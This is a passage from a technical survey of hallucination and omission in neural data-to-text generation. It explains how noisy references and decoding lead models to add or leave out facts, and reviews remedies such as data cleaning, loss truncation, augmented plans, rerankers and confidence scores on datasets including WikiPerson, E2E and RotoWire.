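The model in the first row is the most faithful of the four, but its loss is about four times the minimum. As $p$ approaches 0, the loss grows without limit. Training therefore penalises a model for leaving out a claim that the table doesn't support.

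The same argument applies to whole texts. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, start from an identity that can be written as

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\log \hat{p}(y \mid x)] = \text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \hat{p}) + H(p_{\text{ref}})$$

The left side is the expected loss of the model $\hat{p}$ on reference texts $y$ for inputs $x$. The entropy $H$ measures how varied the references are, which the model can't change. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the references, and is zero only when the two are the same. The model with the lowest possible loss therefore produces unsupported claims as often as the references do.

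Kang and Hashimoto illustrate this with news headlines. One reference headline has Microsoft releasing a software upgrade on "Thursday", but the input text doesn't mention a day. A model that learns to give "Thursday" a high probability here will also invent days for other articles. Kang and Hashimoto classified 300 headlines by hand and found that 35% contained facts that weren't in the input.

Models trained on WikiBio make similar guesses. The infobox for the scientist Frederick Parker-Rhodes lists no occupation, and one of Lebret and colleagues' weaker models described him as an Australian rules footballer who played for Carlton. They explain that the model defaulted to the most common occupation in Wikipedia for a person who has died.

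Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) tested the causal claim directly in *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*. They started with Autochart, a handcrafted dataset whose summaries contain only information from the charts, and made a noisy copy by inserting a sentence written by GPT-2 at a random place in the summaries. They trained T5 on each version and read 50 outputs from each. They found no unsupported content in the outputs from the clean version and 27 unsupported additions in those from the noisy version. The inserted sentences were cruder than the mismatches that occur naturally in datasets, and 43 of the 50 noisy-version outputs were also repetitive, so the size of the effect may not carry over to WikiBio. But the charts and the model were the same, so the difference must come from the added sentences.

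### How decoding can make additions more frequent

In the invented example, a program that picked words at random according to the model's probabilities would add "politician" to about 60% of the outputs. A program that always picked the most probable option would add it to all of them, because adding the word has a probability of 0.6 and leaving it out has a probability of 0.4.

Even a claim that appears in a minority of references can end up in every output. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of the references use the same sentence, which includes an unsupported profession. The other 70% are faithful but split equally among ten wordings, so each has a probability of 7%. A search for the most probable sentence will return the one with the unsupported profession.

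A version of this problem is well studied in machine translation, where some training "translations" are just copies of the source sentence. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out that copies in 1% of the training pairs can be enough to make a copy the most probable output. If a sentence has more than 100 equally probable valid translations, a perfectly trained model gives each of them a probability below 1%, which is less than it gives the copy. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that wide beams, which are better at finding probable outputs, can return such copies.

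In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), about 50% of beam search outputs were copies when around 10% of the training examples were copies. A decoding method that draws many samples and picks the one most similar to the others kept the share below 10%. The training data were the same, so most of the excess came from beam search.

Copies are a special case, though, because they all follow one pattern. Unsupported claims in biographies are much more varied. For example, hardly any reference mentions the band Silkworm. Beam search should therefore favour generic additions, such as common professions, and drop many of the rare ones. This may be why models show no clear amplification overall on WikiPerson. The three models that Liu and colleagues trained on the full data produced between 0.091 and 0.099 unmatched entities per word,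 close to the 0.096 in the references.

Dialogue systems seem to amplify the problem. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) studied datasets in which people chat using a short passage of background knowledge. In one of them, Wizard of Wikipedia, 62% of the human replies contained something that the passage didn't support. GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same data added unsupported content in 81% of its replies. About half of the unsupported human replies in this dataset expressed opinions, feelings or personal experiences, which rarely occur in table descriptions, so these rates are weak evidence about table-to-text generation.

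### Shorter references and smaller tables

Liu and colleagues tested the link on WikiPerson by changing the training data and leaving the test data as they were. They had noticed that the later sentences of a reference were the most likely to contain unsupported entities, so they kept only the first one, two or three sentences. These are some of the results for BART:

| Sentences kept | Records covered by references | Records covered by BART | BART's unmatched entities per word | BART's average length (words) |
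|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.3% | 98.3% | 0.099 | 81.6 |
| Two | 82.8% | 89.6% | 0.067 | 40.9 |
| One | 67.7% | 75.4% | 0.043 | 25.5 |

Keeping only one sentence cut the number of unmatched entities per text from about eight to one. Much of this drop came from the texts being shorter, but the rate per word also fell by more than half. But the discarded sentences also contained table facts, so BART learned to leave out about a quarter of the records. The other two models, a copying model and a Transformer without pretraining, showed the same pattern.

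A second experiment changed the tables instead. Liu and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each reference and removed some or all of the records that it didn't mention. Removing all of them raised BART's coverage of the full test tables from 75.4% to 91.9%, and the other models' coverage by about 15 or 16 percentage points. The likelihood argument explains this too. A model learns to skip records if a third of those in its training tables never appear in the references, but not if all of them do.

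Coverage improved, but additions also increased, even though the references were the same. BART's rate rose from 0.043 to 0.063 unmatched entities per word. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing records leaves the model with less information, so it behaves more like a language model generating text freely, but they didn't test this explanation.

### Training on the cleanest examples

A third approach is to discard the worst examples and leave the rest unchanged. Liu and colleagues ranked all 250,186 training pairs by the number of unmatched entities per word in the reference and trained BART on the cleanest 1%, 5% or 10%. For comparison, they also trained it on random samples of the same sizes.

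| Training data | PARENT | BLEU | Records covered | Unmatched entities per word | Length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 52.54 | 31.16 | 98.3% | 0.099 | 81.6 |
| Random 5% | 52.46 | 26.76 | 98.4% | 0.094 | 61.7 |
| Cleanest 1% | 49.66 | 7.40 | 90.3% | 0.015 | 32.1 |
| Cleanest 5% | 59.25 | 11.80 | 98.9% | 0.018 | 46.7 |
| Cleanest 10% | 59.63 | 12.52 | 99.2% | 0.020 | 56.7 |

A model trained on the cleanest 5% of the pairs, about 12,500, scored almost 7 PARENT points higher than one trained on the full set. A random 5% did about as well as the full set, so for a pretrained model the quality of the examples mattered more than their number. The cleanest 1% was too small and led to lower coverage than the larger clean sets and a lower PARENT score than a random 1% (49.66 versus 51.87).

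Liu and colleagues used the same measure to select the data and to score the outputs, so some of the fall in unmatched entities is to be expected. The PARENT scores are better evidence because they are calculated differently.

BLEU fell from 31 to 12, but the drop doesn't show that the texts were much worse. The model lost n-gram matches by leaving out the unsupported entities in the test references, and it wrote shorter texts, which BLEU penalizes. If the test references average 88 words, like the dataset as a whole, the brevity penalty multiplies the score by about 0.92 for a text of 81.6 words and by 0.41 for one of 46.7. That difference alone would lower a score of 31 to about 14. The shorter texts covered slightly more of the table, so the content they left out was mostly unsupported.

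Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation selects training examples by their loss, so it doesn't need an entity tool. It first trains the model on all the data, then keeps a running estimate of the losses and ignores the examples with the highest ones, up to a chosen share of the data. The idea is that unsupported facts are hard to predict and so raise the loss. In their summarisation experiments, headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest, and more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 contained new facts. People rated the headlines produced with loss truncation as more accurate than those of the baselines.

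This works only if unsupported references have clearly higher losses. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found only a marginal difference in loss between clean and noisy examples on other summarisation and simplification data, so the method couldn't separate them. Common additions are a particular problem, as the invented example with 600 politicians shows. The trained model's loss there is 0.51 when the reference adds the profession and 0.92 when it doesn't, so dropping the highest-loss examples would remove the faithful references first.

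Dropping whole examples also wastes data, since most divergent references are partly faithful. Ji and colleagues make this objection to filtering in general. On E2E, researchers have instead corrected the input to match the text. *Controlled Hallucinations* (2020) keeps every example but gives the model a label for how noisy each one is.

### Plans that include the extra entities

Liu and colleagues also found a way to train on all the references without teaching the model to add unsupported entities, by splitting the task into two steps. First, a planner orders the records and groups them into sentences. It outputs a sequence of attribute names with markers between sentences, and a program fills in the values from the table. A second model then writes the text from the table and the plan.

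In the augmented version, the plans used to train the second model also contain entities that appear in the reference but not in the table. If a reference mentions a cemetery that isn't in the table, the cemetery goes into the plan. Every entity the model has to write during training is therefore in its input. At test time the planner has only the table, so the plan contains no extra entities.

This helps because likelihood training no longer rewards guessing. In the example of the 1,000 invented infoboxes, if the input now includes "politician" for the 600 people whose references use the word, then the word is in the input exactly when it is in the reference. The model with the lowest loss writes it with a probability of 1 when the input contains it and 0 when it doesn't. If the word is missing from every test input, the model should never write it.

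Liu and colleagues compared BART with no plan, an ordinary plan and an augmented plan. They also tested a model trained to write a text from only a list of the entities in it. At test time, this model received the table's values without the attribute names. Three annotators marked every unsupported word in 100 outputs from each system.

| Input to BART | Unsupported words (human) | Unmatched entities per word | Records covered | PARENT | BLEU | Length (words) |
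|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table only | 20.9% | 0.099 | 98.3% | 52.54 | 31.16 | 81.6 |
| Entity list | 12.0% | 0.029 | 97.9% | 43.04 | 17.28 | 50.0 |
| Table and plan | 15.3% | 0.053 | 99.7% | 54.81 | 7.67 | 53.2 |
| Table and augmented plan | 8.1% | 0.006 | 99.7% | 56.75 | 17.12 | 39.7 |

Augmented plans reduced the share of unsupported words from 20.9% to 8.1%. Because the texts were also half as long, the number of such words per text fell from roughly 17 to 3. Unlike truncation, augmented plans didn't lower coverage. The ordinary plan also helped, but less, since its training references still contained entities missing from the input. The entity list came second in the human evaluation but had the lowest PARENT score. Without attribute names, a model can't reliably distinguish a place of birth from a place of death.

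Another test supports the explanation. When Liu and colleagues gave the augmented model plans taken from the test references, including the extra entities, its outputs returned to 81.6 words and BLEU rose to 53.3. The model could still write about those entities when the plan contained them. Comparing these results with the other systems' isn't fair, because a real user wouldn't have the reference.

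The method also works with little data. With only 100 training pairs, augmented plans raised BART's PARENT score from 25.5 to 40.5 compared with no plan, and lowered its rate of unmatched entities from 0.077 to 0.008.

The entity count fell by 94%, but in the human evaluation the share of words that annotators marked fell by only 61%. The entity tool misses most professions and actions, so additions of those kinds never enter the plans, and the model still learns to guess them.

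The outputs for Tom J. Murray, an American politician, show the improvement and the unsupported content that remains. Without a plan, BART wrote that he "was interred in Jackson 's Oakwood Cemetery". The table doesn't mention a burial, and Murray's grave is in a different cemetery. Liu and colleagues conclude from such errors that BART learned to add these details from the WikiPerson references rather than recalling facts from its pretraining. The text generated with an augmented plan doesn't mention a burial. They describe this text as free of hallucination, but it says that Murray graduated from the "law department" of Union University, and the table gives only the university.

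Training on only the cleanest 5% of the data is much simpler than using augmented plans, and it gave a higher PARENT score (59.25 versus 56.75). Liu and colleagues didn't include that model in the human evaluation, so it is unclear which method leaves fewer unsupported words.

### Removing unsupported sentences

When a reference has several sentences, researchers can delete only the unsupported ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did this for reference summaries of charts from the statistics website Statista. In a sample of 50 summaries, 20 contained information that wasn't in the chart. They split each summary into sentences and used an entailment classifier to estimate whether the chart's data implied each one. They kept only the sentences that scored above 0.3 in the training set.

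The classifier made many mistakes. It filtered only 69 of 100 summaries correctly, perhaps because its training data were pairs of ordinary sentences and not tables written out as text. Even so, the cleaning helped. Native English speakers compared 50 outputs from T5 trained on the original summaries with 50 from T5 trained on the cleaned ones:

| Training summaries | Outputs with outside information | Outputs with correct values | Informativeness (out of 5) |
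|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38% | 56% | 3.80 |
| Cleaned | 17% | 76% | 3.60 |

The first two differences are statistically significant, but the small drop in informativeness is not. The cleaned model's outputs were shorter, and 28% of them were a single sentence. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues expected this, because the filter removes sentences without adding supported ones in their place. The method also wouldn't suit WikiBio, where each reference is one sentence and deleting it would remove the whole example.

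Some of the divergence in the chart data arose because an earlier system left the chart's title out of the input, so the model had to guess what the numbers described. Adding the title to that system's input format raised BLEU from 26.1 to 31.0 and lowered an automatic estimate of contradictions from 67.8 to 23.5. When the omitted information is available, restoring it is better than deleting the sentence that depends on it, because the model can then make the claim faithfully.

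### Additions with clean references

Clean references were enough to prevent additions in the 50 Autochart outputs, but they aren't enough in general, as ToTTo shows most clearly. In a human evaluation, Parikh and colleagues found that 93.6% of ToTTo's references were faithful, compared with 76.2% and 73.6% of the outputs from their two best models, the higher-scoring of which was a Transformer initialised with the pretrained model BERT. If the models had only reproduced the error rate of the references, about 6% of their outputs would have been unfaithful, rather than 24% or more. The training references may be somewhat noisier than the evaluation references, which the 93.6% describes, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

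Some unfaithful outputs contain wrong values, and others add unsupported claims. In one example, the reference says that Western Province lost a 1939 Currie Cup rugby match to Transvaal by 17–6. The model wrote that it was the first Currie Cup and that Western Province won. Parikh and colleagues note that words like "first" and "winning" sound reasonable but have no support in the table.

Other errors involve claims that take some reasoning to derive from the table. In a sample of 100 ToTTo sentences, 21% required logical, numerical or similar reasoning, and 12% required background information. In one reference, the 1956 motorcycle racing season had six grand prix races, which a reader can work out by counting rows. The model wrote "eight". Training a model that can't count the rows is much like training it on a table that lacks the number. The reference still contains a number, so maximum-likelihood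 training rewards a guess.

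## Why facts are left out, and how models are made to cover them

Models trained with maximum likelihood learn to omit facts in the same way they learn to add them. If 5% of the references omit an input value, and nothing in the input shows which ones will, the model with the lowest loss also omits it 5% of the time. Longer inputs make it more likely that a text will omit something. If a model omits each value independently 5% of the time, about 86% of its texts are complete when the input has three values, but only 66% when it has eight ($0.95^3$ and $0.95^8$).

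### Why models skip records

The best-supported explanation for omissions on E2E is that the human references also leave out values. In *Char2char Generation with Reranking for the E2E NLG Challenge*, Agarwal, Dymetman and Gaussier (2018) describe a model that writes restaurant descriptions one character at a time. Its main error was omission, and they found no additions. They saw similar omissions in the references.

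The test inputs are also longer than the training inputs, with 6.91 values on average compared with 5.52, and many contain all eight possible attributes. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, suggest that this may contribute, but they didn't test it separately. Long inputs are harder. Agarwal and colleagues found that a fully correct output was much rarer among their model's 20 best candidates when the input had seven or eight values.

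On datasets that require content selection, a model should learn to skip some records. But the training data doesn't show whether a writer left out a value on purpose or forgot it. A model can therefore learn to drop minor attributes on E2E, as it does on WikiBio, even if the user wants all of them.

Removing unsupported content from the references can also lead to omissions, as it did on WikiPerson. Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, deleted the words they had labelled as unsupported from WikiBio's training references. The model's sentences shortened from 13.8 to 12.0 words, and PARENT recall fell from 45.0% to 42.5%.

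Finally, decoding may favour short outputs, for the same reason that it can favour a common unsupported claim. The text can end in only one way, but the probability of stating another value is split among several wordings. A search for the most probable text can therefore stop early, even if the model assigns a low probability to omitting the value.

There is little evidence on how much this matters in practice. Agarwal and colleagues used a length penalty, which offsets the disadvantage of longer candidates, but their model still omitted values. On RotoWire, Wiseman and colleagues found that widening the beam from one to five raised the number of table records in their best model's summaries from 9.1 to 12.6.

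### Cleaning the E2E data

Dušek and colleagues tested the effect of the references directly. They wrote a script that uses regular expressions to find the values of E2E's attributes in a text. When a text and its input disagreed, the script changed the input. For example, one input describes Cotto, a coffee shop by the riverside that charges less than £20. One of its references puts Cotto in the city centre and doesn't mention the price, so the script changed the area and deleted the price range for that pair.

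By the script's count, the original training references had a slot error rate of 17.7%. A manual check of 200 cleaned examples found at least one mistake by the script in 39 of them, a slot error rate of 4.2%.

The researchers then trained TGen, an encoder-decoder with attention that had been the baseline in the E2E challenge. They also made two partly cleaned training sets, one that corrected only missing values and one that corrected only added values. These are the results on the original test set, averaged over five runs. All figures are percentages, and the last column is for TGen with a reranker, which picks the best of several candidates:

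| Training data | Added | Missing | Wrong | Slot error rate | With reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06 | 15.77 | 0.11 | 15.94 | 4.27 |
| Only added values corrected | 0.01 | 13.08 | 0.00 | 13.09 | 3.09 |
| Only missing values corrected | 0.14 | 2.26 | 0.22 | 2.61 | 0.53 |
| Fully cleaned | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Almost all of the plain model's errors were omissions. Cleaning the training data reduced its slot error rate by 94% and raised the share of outputs with no errors from 31% to 94%. Cleaning alone also reduced errors more than adding the reranker to a model trained on the original data (a slot error rate of 0.97% versus 4.27%). With the reranker, cleaning hardly changed BLEU (66.4 before and 66.2 after).

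Correcting only the missing values achieved most of this gain. The script deletes from each training input the values that its text skips, so every remaining value appears in the text and likelihood training no longer rewards skipping. Correcting only the added values did much less, since the model already rarely added any.

The same script cleaned the data and scored the outputs, which could have exaggerated the improvement. It also can't detect additions outside the eight attributes, such as a claim that a restaurant delivers. But a manual check gave similar results. In 100 outputs from the system with the reranker, the researchers found 22 missing values after training on the original data and 23 when only additions had been corrected. They found one when only omissions had been corrected and none after full cleaning. None of the four samples contained added or wrong values.

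Cleaning also made the training inputs more varied, which may account for some of the gain. The number of distinct inputs rose from 4,862 to 8,362, and their lengths varied more. Dušek and colleagues argue that the accuracy of the cleaned data is the more likely explanation, because cleaning also helped on a cleaned test set with equally varied inputs, where the plain model's slot error rate fell from 10.3% to 1.7%. But the model trained on clean data had more varied training inputs in both tests, so this result doesn't separate the two effects. The researchers planned further experiments to do so.

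### A gate for values not yet expressed

Other methods change the model instead of the data. The SC-LSTM of Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, keeps a running list of what the text still has to express. The list is a vector $\mathbf{d}$ that starts with a 1 for every value in the input. At each word, a gate $\mathbf{r}_t$ updates it:

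$$\mathbf{r}_t = \sigma(W_{wr}\mathbf{w}_t + \alpha W_{hr}\mathbf{h}_{t-1}), \qquad \mathbf{d}_t = \mathbf{r}_t \odot \mathbf{d}_{t-1}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_t$ is the current word, $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$ is the decoder's previous state, $W_{wr}$ and $W_{hr}$ are learned weights, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. For example, after the words "does not allow children", the entry for that attribute should drop to nearly 0. It can't rise again, because the gate never multiplies by more than 1. The decoder adds a term based on $\mathbf{d}_t$ to its memory at every step, so the values still on the list influence the next word.

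Training adds two penalties to the usual word loss. If $\delta_t$ is the size of the change that word $t$ makes to the list, the loss for a text of $n$ words is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + \|\mathbf{d}_n\| + \eta\,\big(\xi^{\delta_1} + \dots + \xi^{\delta_n}\big)$$

The term $\|\mathbf{d}_n\|$ penalises anything left on the list after the last word. The sum penalises removing several values at once. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\xi = 100$, a change of size 1 adds a penalty of 0.01 and a change of size 2 adds a penalty of 1. Both penalties depend on the list, not the text, so the gate can keep both low by removing a value that the text hasn't expressed.

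Wen and colleagues tested the model on short replies about restaurants and hotels in San Francisco. An ordinary LSTM without the gate had slot error rates of 1.79% for restaurants and 1.93% for hotels. Adding the gate lowered them to 0.62% and 0.78%, and a two-layer version reached 0.46% and 0.41%. All of these systems also generated 20 candidates and used slot errors to rank them.

The gate did much worse on E2E. Dušek and colleagues measured a slot error rate of 31.5% for the SC-LSTM trained on the original data and 29.4% when it was trained on the cleaned data. Even with clean data, it missed 17.4% of the values and got another 8.1% wrong. They suspect the main problem was delexicalisation, which replaces values in the text with placeholders and fills them in afterwards. The SC-LSTM relies on it, and E2E seems to need more of it than the model can handle. The San Francisco inputs were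 also much shorter, averaging only about two values.

### Choosing among candidates

A reranker chooses among the generator's candidate texts without changing the generator. TGen uses a classifier to estimate which values each beam search candidate expresses, compares those values with the input, and picks the candidate with the fewest differences.

On the original E2E data, the reranker cut the slot error rate from 15.9% to 4.3%. When Dušek and colleagues replaced the classifier with their script, the rate fell to 1.8%. The same script scored the outputs, so 1.8% is roughly the best any reranker could have achieved with those candidates. A reranker can't produce a complete text if every candidate omits something.

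Agarwal and colleagues tried two other ways of checking. One was a reverse model that predicts the input from the text. If a candidate text omits the price, the predicted input should lack it too. Their program chose the highest-ranked candidate whose predicted input matched the real input exactly, or the top candidate if none matched.

The other was a classifier trained on artificial omissions. Each omission was created by adding a value to the input of a matched pair without changing the text. This assumes that the original text covers every value in its input, which is often false on E2E. Using manually checked pairs would reduce the reliance on these labels but would cost more.

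Both rerankers made the texts more complete, but BLEU fell from 0.667 to 0.666 with the reverse model and to 0.653 with the classifier. A drop is unsurprising when the references themselves omit values. The researchers still chose the classifier version as their main entry in the challenge.

### Attention to one record at a time

Shen, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Data-to-Text Generation via Jointly Learning the Segmentation and Correspondence*, built coverage into the generation process. Their model writes a text in segments, each describing one record. It first picks a record, based on the text so far and the record it has just described. It then writes a few words with attention only on that record, ends the segment and picks another. If $c$ is the chosen record, the attention weight on table position $s$ is

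$$\alpha_{s,t} = \frac{e^{f(\mathbf{s}_s,\mathbf{h}_t)}\,\mathbb{1}[s \in c]}{\sum_{s'} e^{f(\mathbf{s}_{s'},\mathbf{h}_t)}\,\mathbb{1}[s' \in c]}$$

where $f$ measures how well a table position matches the decoder's state. Positions outside the record get a weight of exactly 0. An empty "null record" handles phrases like "it is" that don't express any value.

Because the training data don't label which words belong to which record, training sums the probability of the reference text over every way of dividing it into segments and assigning them to records. Dynamic programming makes this sum feasible. An extra loss term keeps the expected number of segments within one of the number of records. If segments are too long, the model might assign "is a French pub" to the food record alone, without accounting for the fact that the place is a pub.

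Three rules apply during decoding. A segment can't be empty, the model can't use a record twice, and the text can't end until every record has had a segment. Human annotators counted the errors in outputs for 120 E2E inputs and 140 WebNLG inputs:

| System | E2E: wrong | E2E: missing | WebNLG: wrong | WebNLG: repeated | WebNLG: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copying model | 15 | 29 | 43 | 26 | 42 |
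| Segments | 0 | 15 | 26 | 19 | 31 |
| Segments, no record twice | 0 | 13 | 18 | 2 | 24 |
| Segments, all three rules | 0 | 3 | 23 | 4 | 5 |

Restricting attention reduced wrong facts as well as omissions. In one example, the ordinary model described a moderately priced riverside restaurant as "low-priced" and located in the city centre. When it wrote "low", its attention was on attributes other than price. The segment model gave the right price and location.

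The rule that every record must have a segment accounts for most of the remaining drop in omissions. On E2E, the full system missed fewer facts than the best template system from the E2E challenge, which missed 10. On WebNLG, however, the rule raised the number of wrong facts from 18 to 23. Shen and colleagues explain that a model has more chances to make mistakes when it must keep writing until it has used every record.

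The rule also guarantees only that each record has a segment, not that the segment's words express the record. In the three remaining E2E omissions, the model had assigned a full stop to one of the records.

The method assumes that a text should express every input record, which is true for WebNLG and roughly true for E2E. On WikiBio, the model would have to fit about 20 fields into one sentence. On RotoWire, a summary couldn't end until it had a segment for each of 628 records.

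### Recovering the table from the text

A reconstruction loss encourages coverage during training. A second network receives the decoder's hidden states $\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_n$ and tries to predict the table from them. In its simplest form, the extra loss for a table with $K$ records is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log q(r_k \mid \mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_n)$$

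where $q$ is the probability that the second network gives to the correct record. If the states contain no trace of a record, this probability is low and the loss is high. The hope is that a decoder that keeps every record in its states will also put it into words. But a hidden state can contain a value that the text never mentions, so a low reconstruction loss doesn't prove that the text is complete.

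The reconstruction loss conflicts with content selection. A good basketball summary leaves out most of the substitutes' rebounds, and the word loss trains the model to omit them too, but the reconstruction loss penalises the model whenever those numbers can't be recovered from the hidden states. A large weight on the reconstruction loss makes the model retain details that don't belong in the summary, while a small weight has little effect on coverage.

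Wiseman and colleagues used a softer version on RotoWire. They divided the decoder's states into blocks $\mathbf{b}_i$ and made $M$ predictions from each, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \min_{r \in T}\big[-\log p_m(r \mid \mathbf{b}_i)\big]$$

Because of the minimum, each prediction only has to match some record in the table. No particular record has to be recoverable, so a summary can leave most of them out. This largely avoids the conflict but puts little pressure on the model to cover more records.

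The results fit this explanation. With a beam of five, the reconstruction loss raised one copying model's precision, the share of facts extracted from its output that match the table, from 47.0% to 62.1%. But its recall, the share of the human summary's records that the output also mentioned, rose only from 26.1% to 26.3%. A model with a different copy mechanism and no reconstruction loss did better on both (71.1% and 27.3%). A simple template system had a recall of 65.5%, helped by listing about 50 records per game.

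*Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (Wang, 2020) avoids the conflict in another way. A planner first selects the records to mention. Whenever the text contains a number, the model must identify which of the selected cells it came from, using only the row and column labels. Unselected records don't enter the loss. The gains were modest. Precision rose from 94.2% to 95.7% and recall from 55.2% to 56.9%. In a manual check of 30 games, the share of sentences with wrong claims fell from 11.8% to 8.9%, and repetition fell from 9.2% to 3.7%.

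These results come from a purified version of RotoWire. Wang found that about 40% of the content in the original summaries didn't correspond directly to table records, and removed most of it. Purifying the training summaries seems to have helped precision more than reconstruction did. It raised the same planning system's precision from 87.5% to 91.5%, but this was measured on the original test set, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. Recall fell by about two points.

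Rebuffel and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is only marginally effective on noisy datasets because it contradicts content selection. They didn't test this themselves but cite Wang, whose reconstruction experiment used the purified data. The nearly unchanged recall on the original RotoWire is more direct evidence, but it comes from one version of the loss and an early model. Wiseman and colleagues also tried a noisier set of summaries written by basketball fans, but all their models did so badly on it (the best BLEU score was 1.78) that the results aren't evidence for or against reconstruction. *Neural Data-to-Text Generation with Dynamic Content Planning* (2020) reports better results on RotoWire with another form of record reconstruction, but the system still made factual mistakes, which the paper attributes to background knowledge missing from the input.

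### Omissions in weather reports

It can be hard to decide which omissions a system should avoid. González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, using data from MeteoGalicia, the weather agency of Galicia in Spain. Each table gives the state of the sky in 32 zones for the morning, afternoon and night, 96 values in all. The meteorologists' descriptions average only 186 characters and mention two or three weather conditions.

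The researchers trained a Transformer on these pairs but didn't try to build the best possible system, because they needed errors to study. A program then checked whether each condition in the table appeared in the text and vice versa. It found omissions in 160 of the 272 test texts. It also found 46 hallucinations. In 35 of them, the text gave a condition that wasn't in the table, and in the other 11 it put a condition in the wrong part of the region.

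A meteorologist reviewed a random sample of the omissions and considered many of them acceptable. In one case, the table included high clouds and the text forecast open skies, which the meteorologist accepted as correct. The program matched only exact names, so it also counted a fact as omitted when the text used a synonym. The figure of 160 is therefore a poor estimate of how many texts lacked something a reader needed.

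The meteorologist also accepted 12 of the 46 hallucinations. One generated forecast included hail when the table listed only showers, and the meteorologist explained that occasional hail is possible when it rains across the whole region. The forecast is still unfaithful, because the table doesn't imply hail, but an expert might well have written the same thing. In four of the 12 cases, the human reference also mentioned weather that wasn't in the table.

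Overall, the meteorologist judged hallucinations more harshly than omissions, and sometimes preferred a text that left something out. Forcing the model to name every condition would have removed the omissions, but it would also have produced the long, repetitive reports the meteorologist wanted to avoid.

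## Words that come from the language model instead of the table

Noisy references explain why a model learns to add an occupation when the infobox has none. A second explanation is that the decoder may write a word because it fits the sentence so far, without using the table at all. Researchers use the term "language prior" for this tendency to continue with whatever usually comes next.

In an example from Tian and colleagues, the next word after "Christian Campbell is" is probably "a", "an" or "the", which a model can predict from patterns in English alone. After "Christian Campbell is an", the model might write "American" because the infobox lists a US nationality, or because "American" often follows "is an". Nothing in an ordinary decoder controls whether the word comes from the infobox or from the common phrase. Tian and colleagues consider this lack of control a general cause of hallucination.

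The two explanations overlap, since the model also learns from the references which words usually come next. But the language prior could explain some additions by models trained on clean references, such as the "first" Currie Cup on ToTTo. It also suggests a different remedy, constraining the decoder instead of changing the data.

An early test of the idea comes from image captioning. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) compares wrongly mentioned objects with the predictions of two other models, one given only the image and one given only the preceding words. In one example, a caption mentions a fork that isn't in the picture. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's top prediction was "fork".

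### A confidence score for each word

The simplest way to find additions would be to look for improbable words. Tian and colleagues found that this often fails, because an invented word can have a probability above 0.5. They looked at attention instead. If $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the weighted average of the table vectors at word $t$, and $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the decoder's own vector, their attention score is

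$$A_t = \frac{\|\mathbf{a}_t\|}{\|\mathbf{a}_t\| + \|\mathbf{h}_t\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector. If the lengths are 1 and 4, the score is 0.2. In a model with a copy mechanism, copying counts as full use of the table, so the score becomes $p_{\text{gen}}A_t + (1 - p_{\text{gen}})$. With $p_{\text{gen}} = 0.1$, the 0.2 rises to 0.92.

The score was typically about 0.9 for copied words and 0.4 for words generated from information in the table. It was about 0.2 when the relevant record was missing, but also for words like "is" and "the", which don't need support from a table. To separate these two cases, Tian and colleagues added a base language model, which learns from the same texts without seeing the tables. If it can predict a word about as well as the full model can, the word is probably part of a template. With $P_B$ as the base model's probability, the confidence score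 is

$$C_t = A_t + (1 - A_t)\,P_B(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

It is low only when the decoder makes little use of the table for a word that the base model can't predict either. An earlier version of the score, which the results below come from, also multiplies $A_t$ by the full model's probability $P$. Here are both versions for three words, using invented probabilities and typical attention scores:

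| Word | $A_t$ | $P$ | $P_B$ | Confidence | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" (template) | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| "Brooklyn" (in the table) | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| "attorney" (unsupported) | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The score works only if the base model learns templates and not facts. If the base model gave "American" a probability of 0.7 after "is an", an unsupported "American" would get a confidence of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. Tian and colleagues therefore limit the base model's input by multiplying the vector for each preceding word by $(1 - A_t)P_B$. In the example, "is" keeps a weight of 0.76, but "Brooklyn" keeps only 0.005. This hides most names and places, but it doesn't stop the base model from learning that "American" is common after "is an".

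### Training on the confident words

The score also affects training. For each reference text, the program samples a shorter sequence by keeping some words and skipping others, and the model learns to generate only the words it kept. The probability of keeping a word is

$$Q_t(\text{keep}) = \frac{C_t^{\rho}}{C_t^{\rho} + \gamma^{\rho}}$$

For the copying model, $\rho$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 1/16. With the earlier version of the score, the program would keep "is" 80% of the time, "Brooklyn" 78% and "attorney" 60%.

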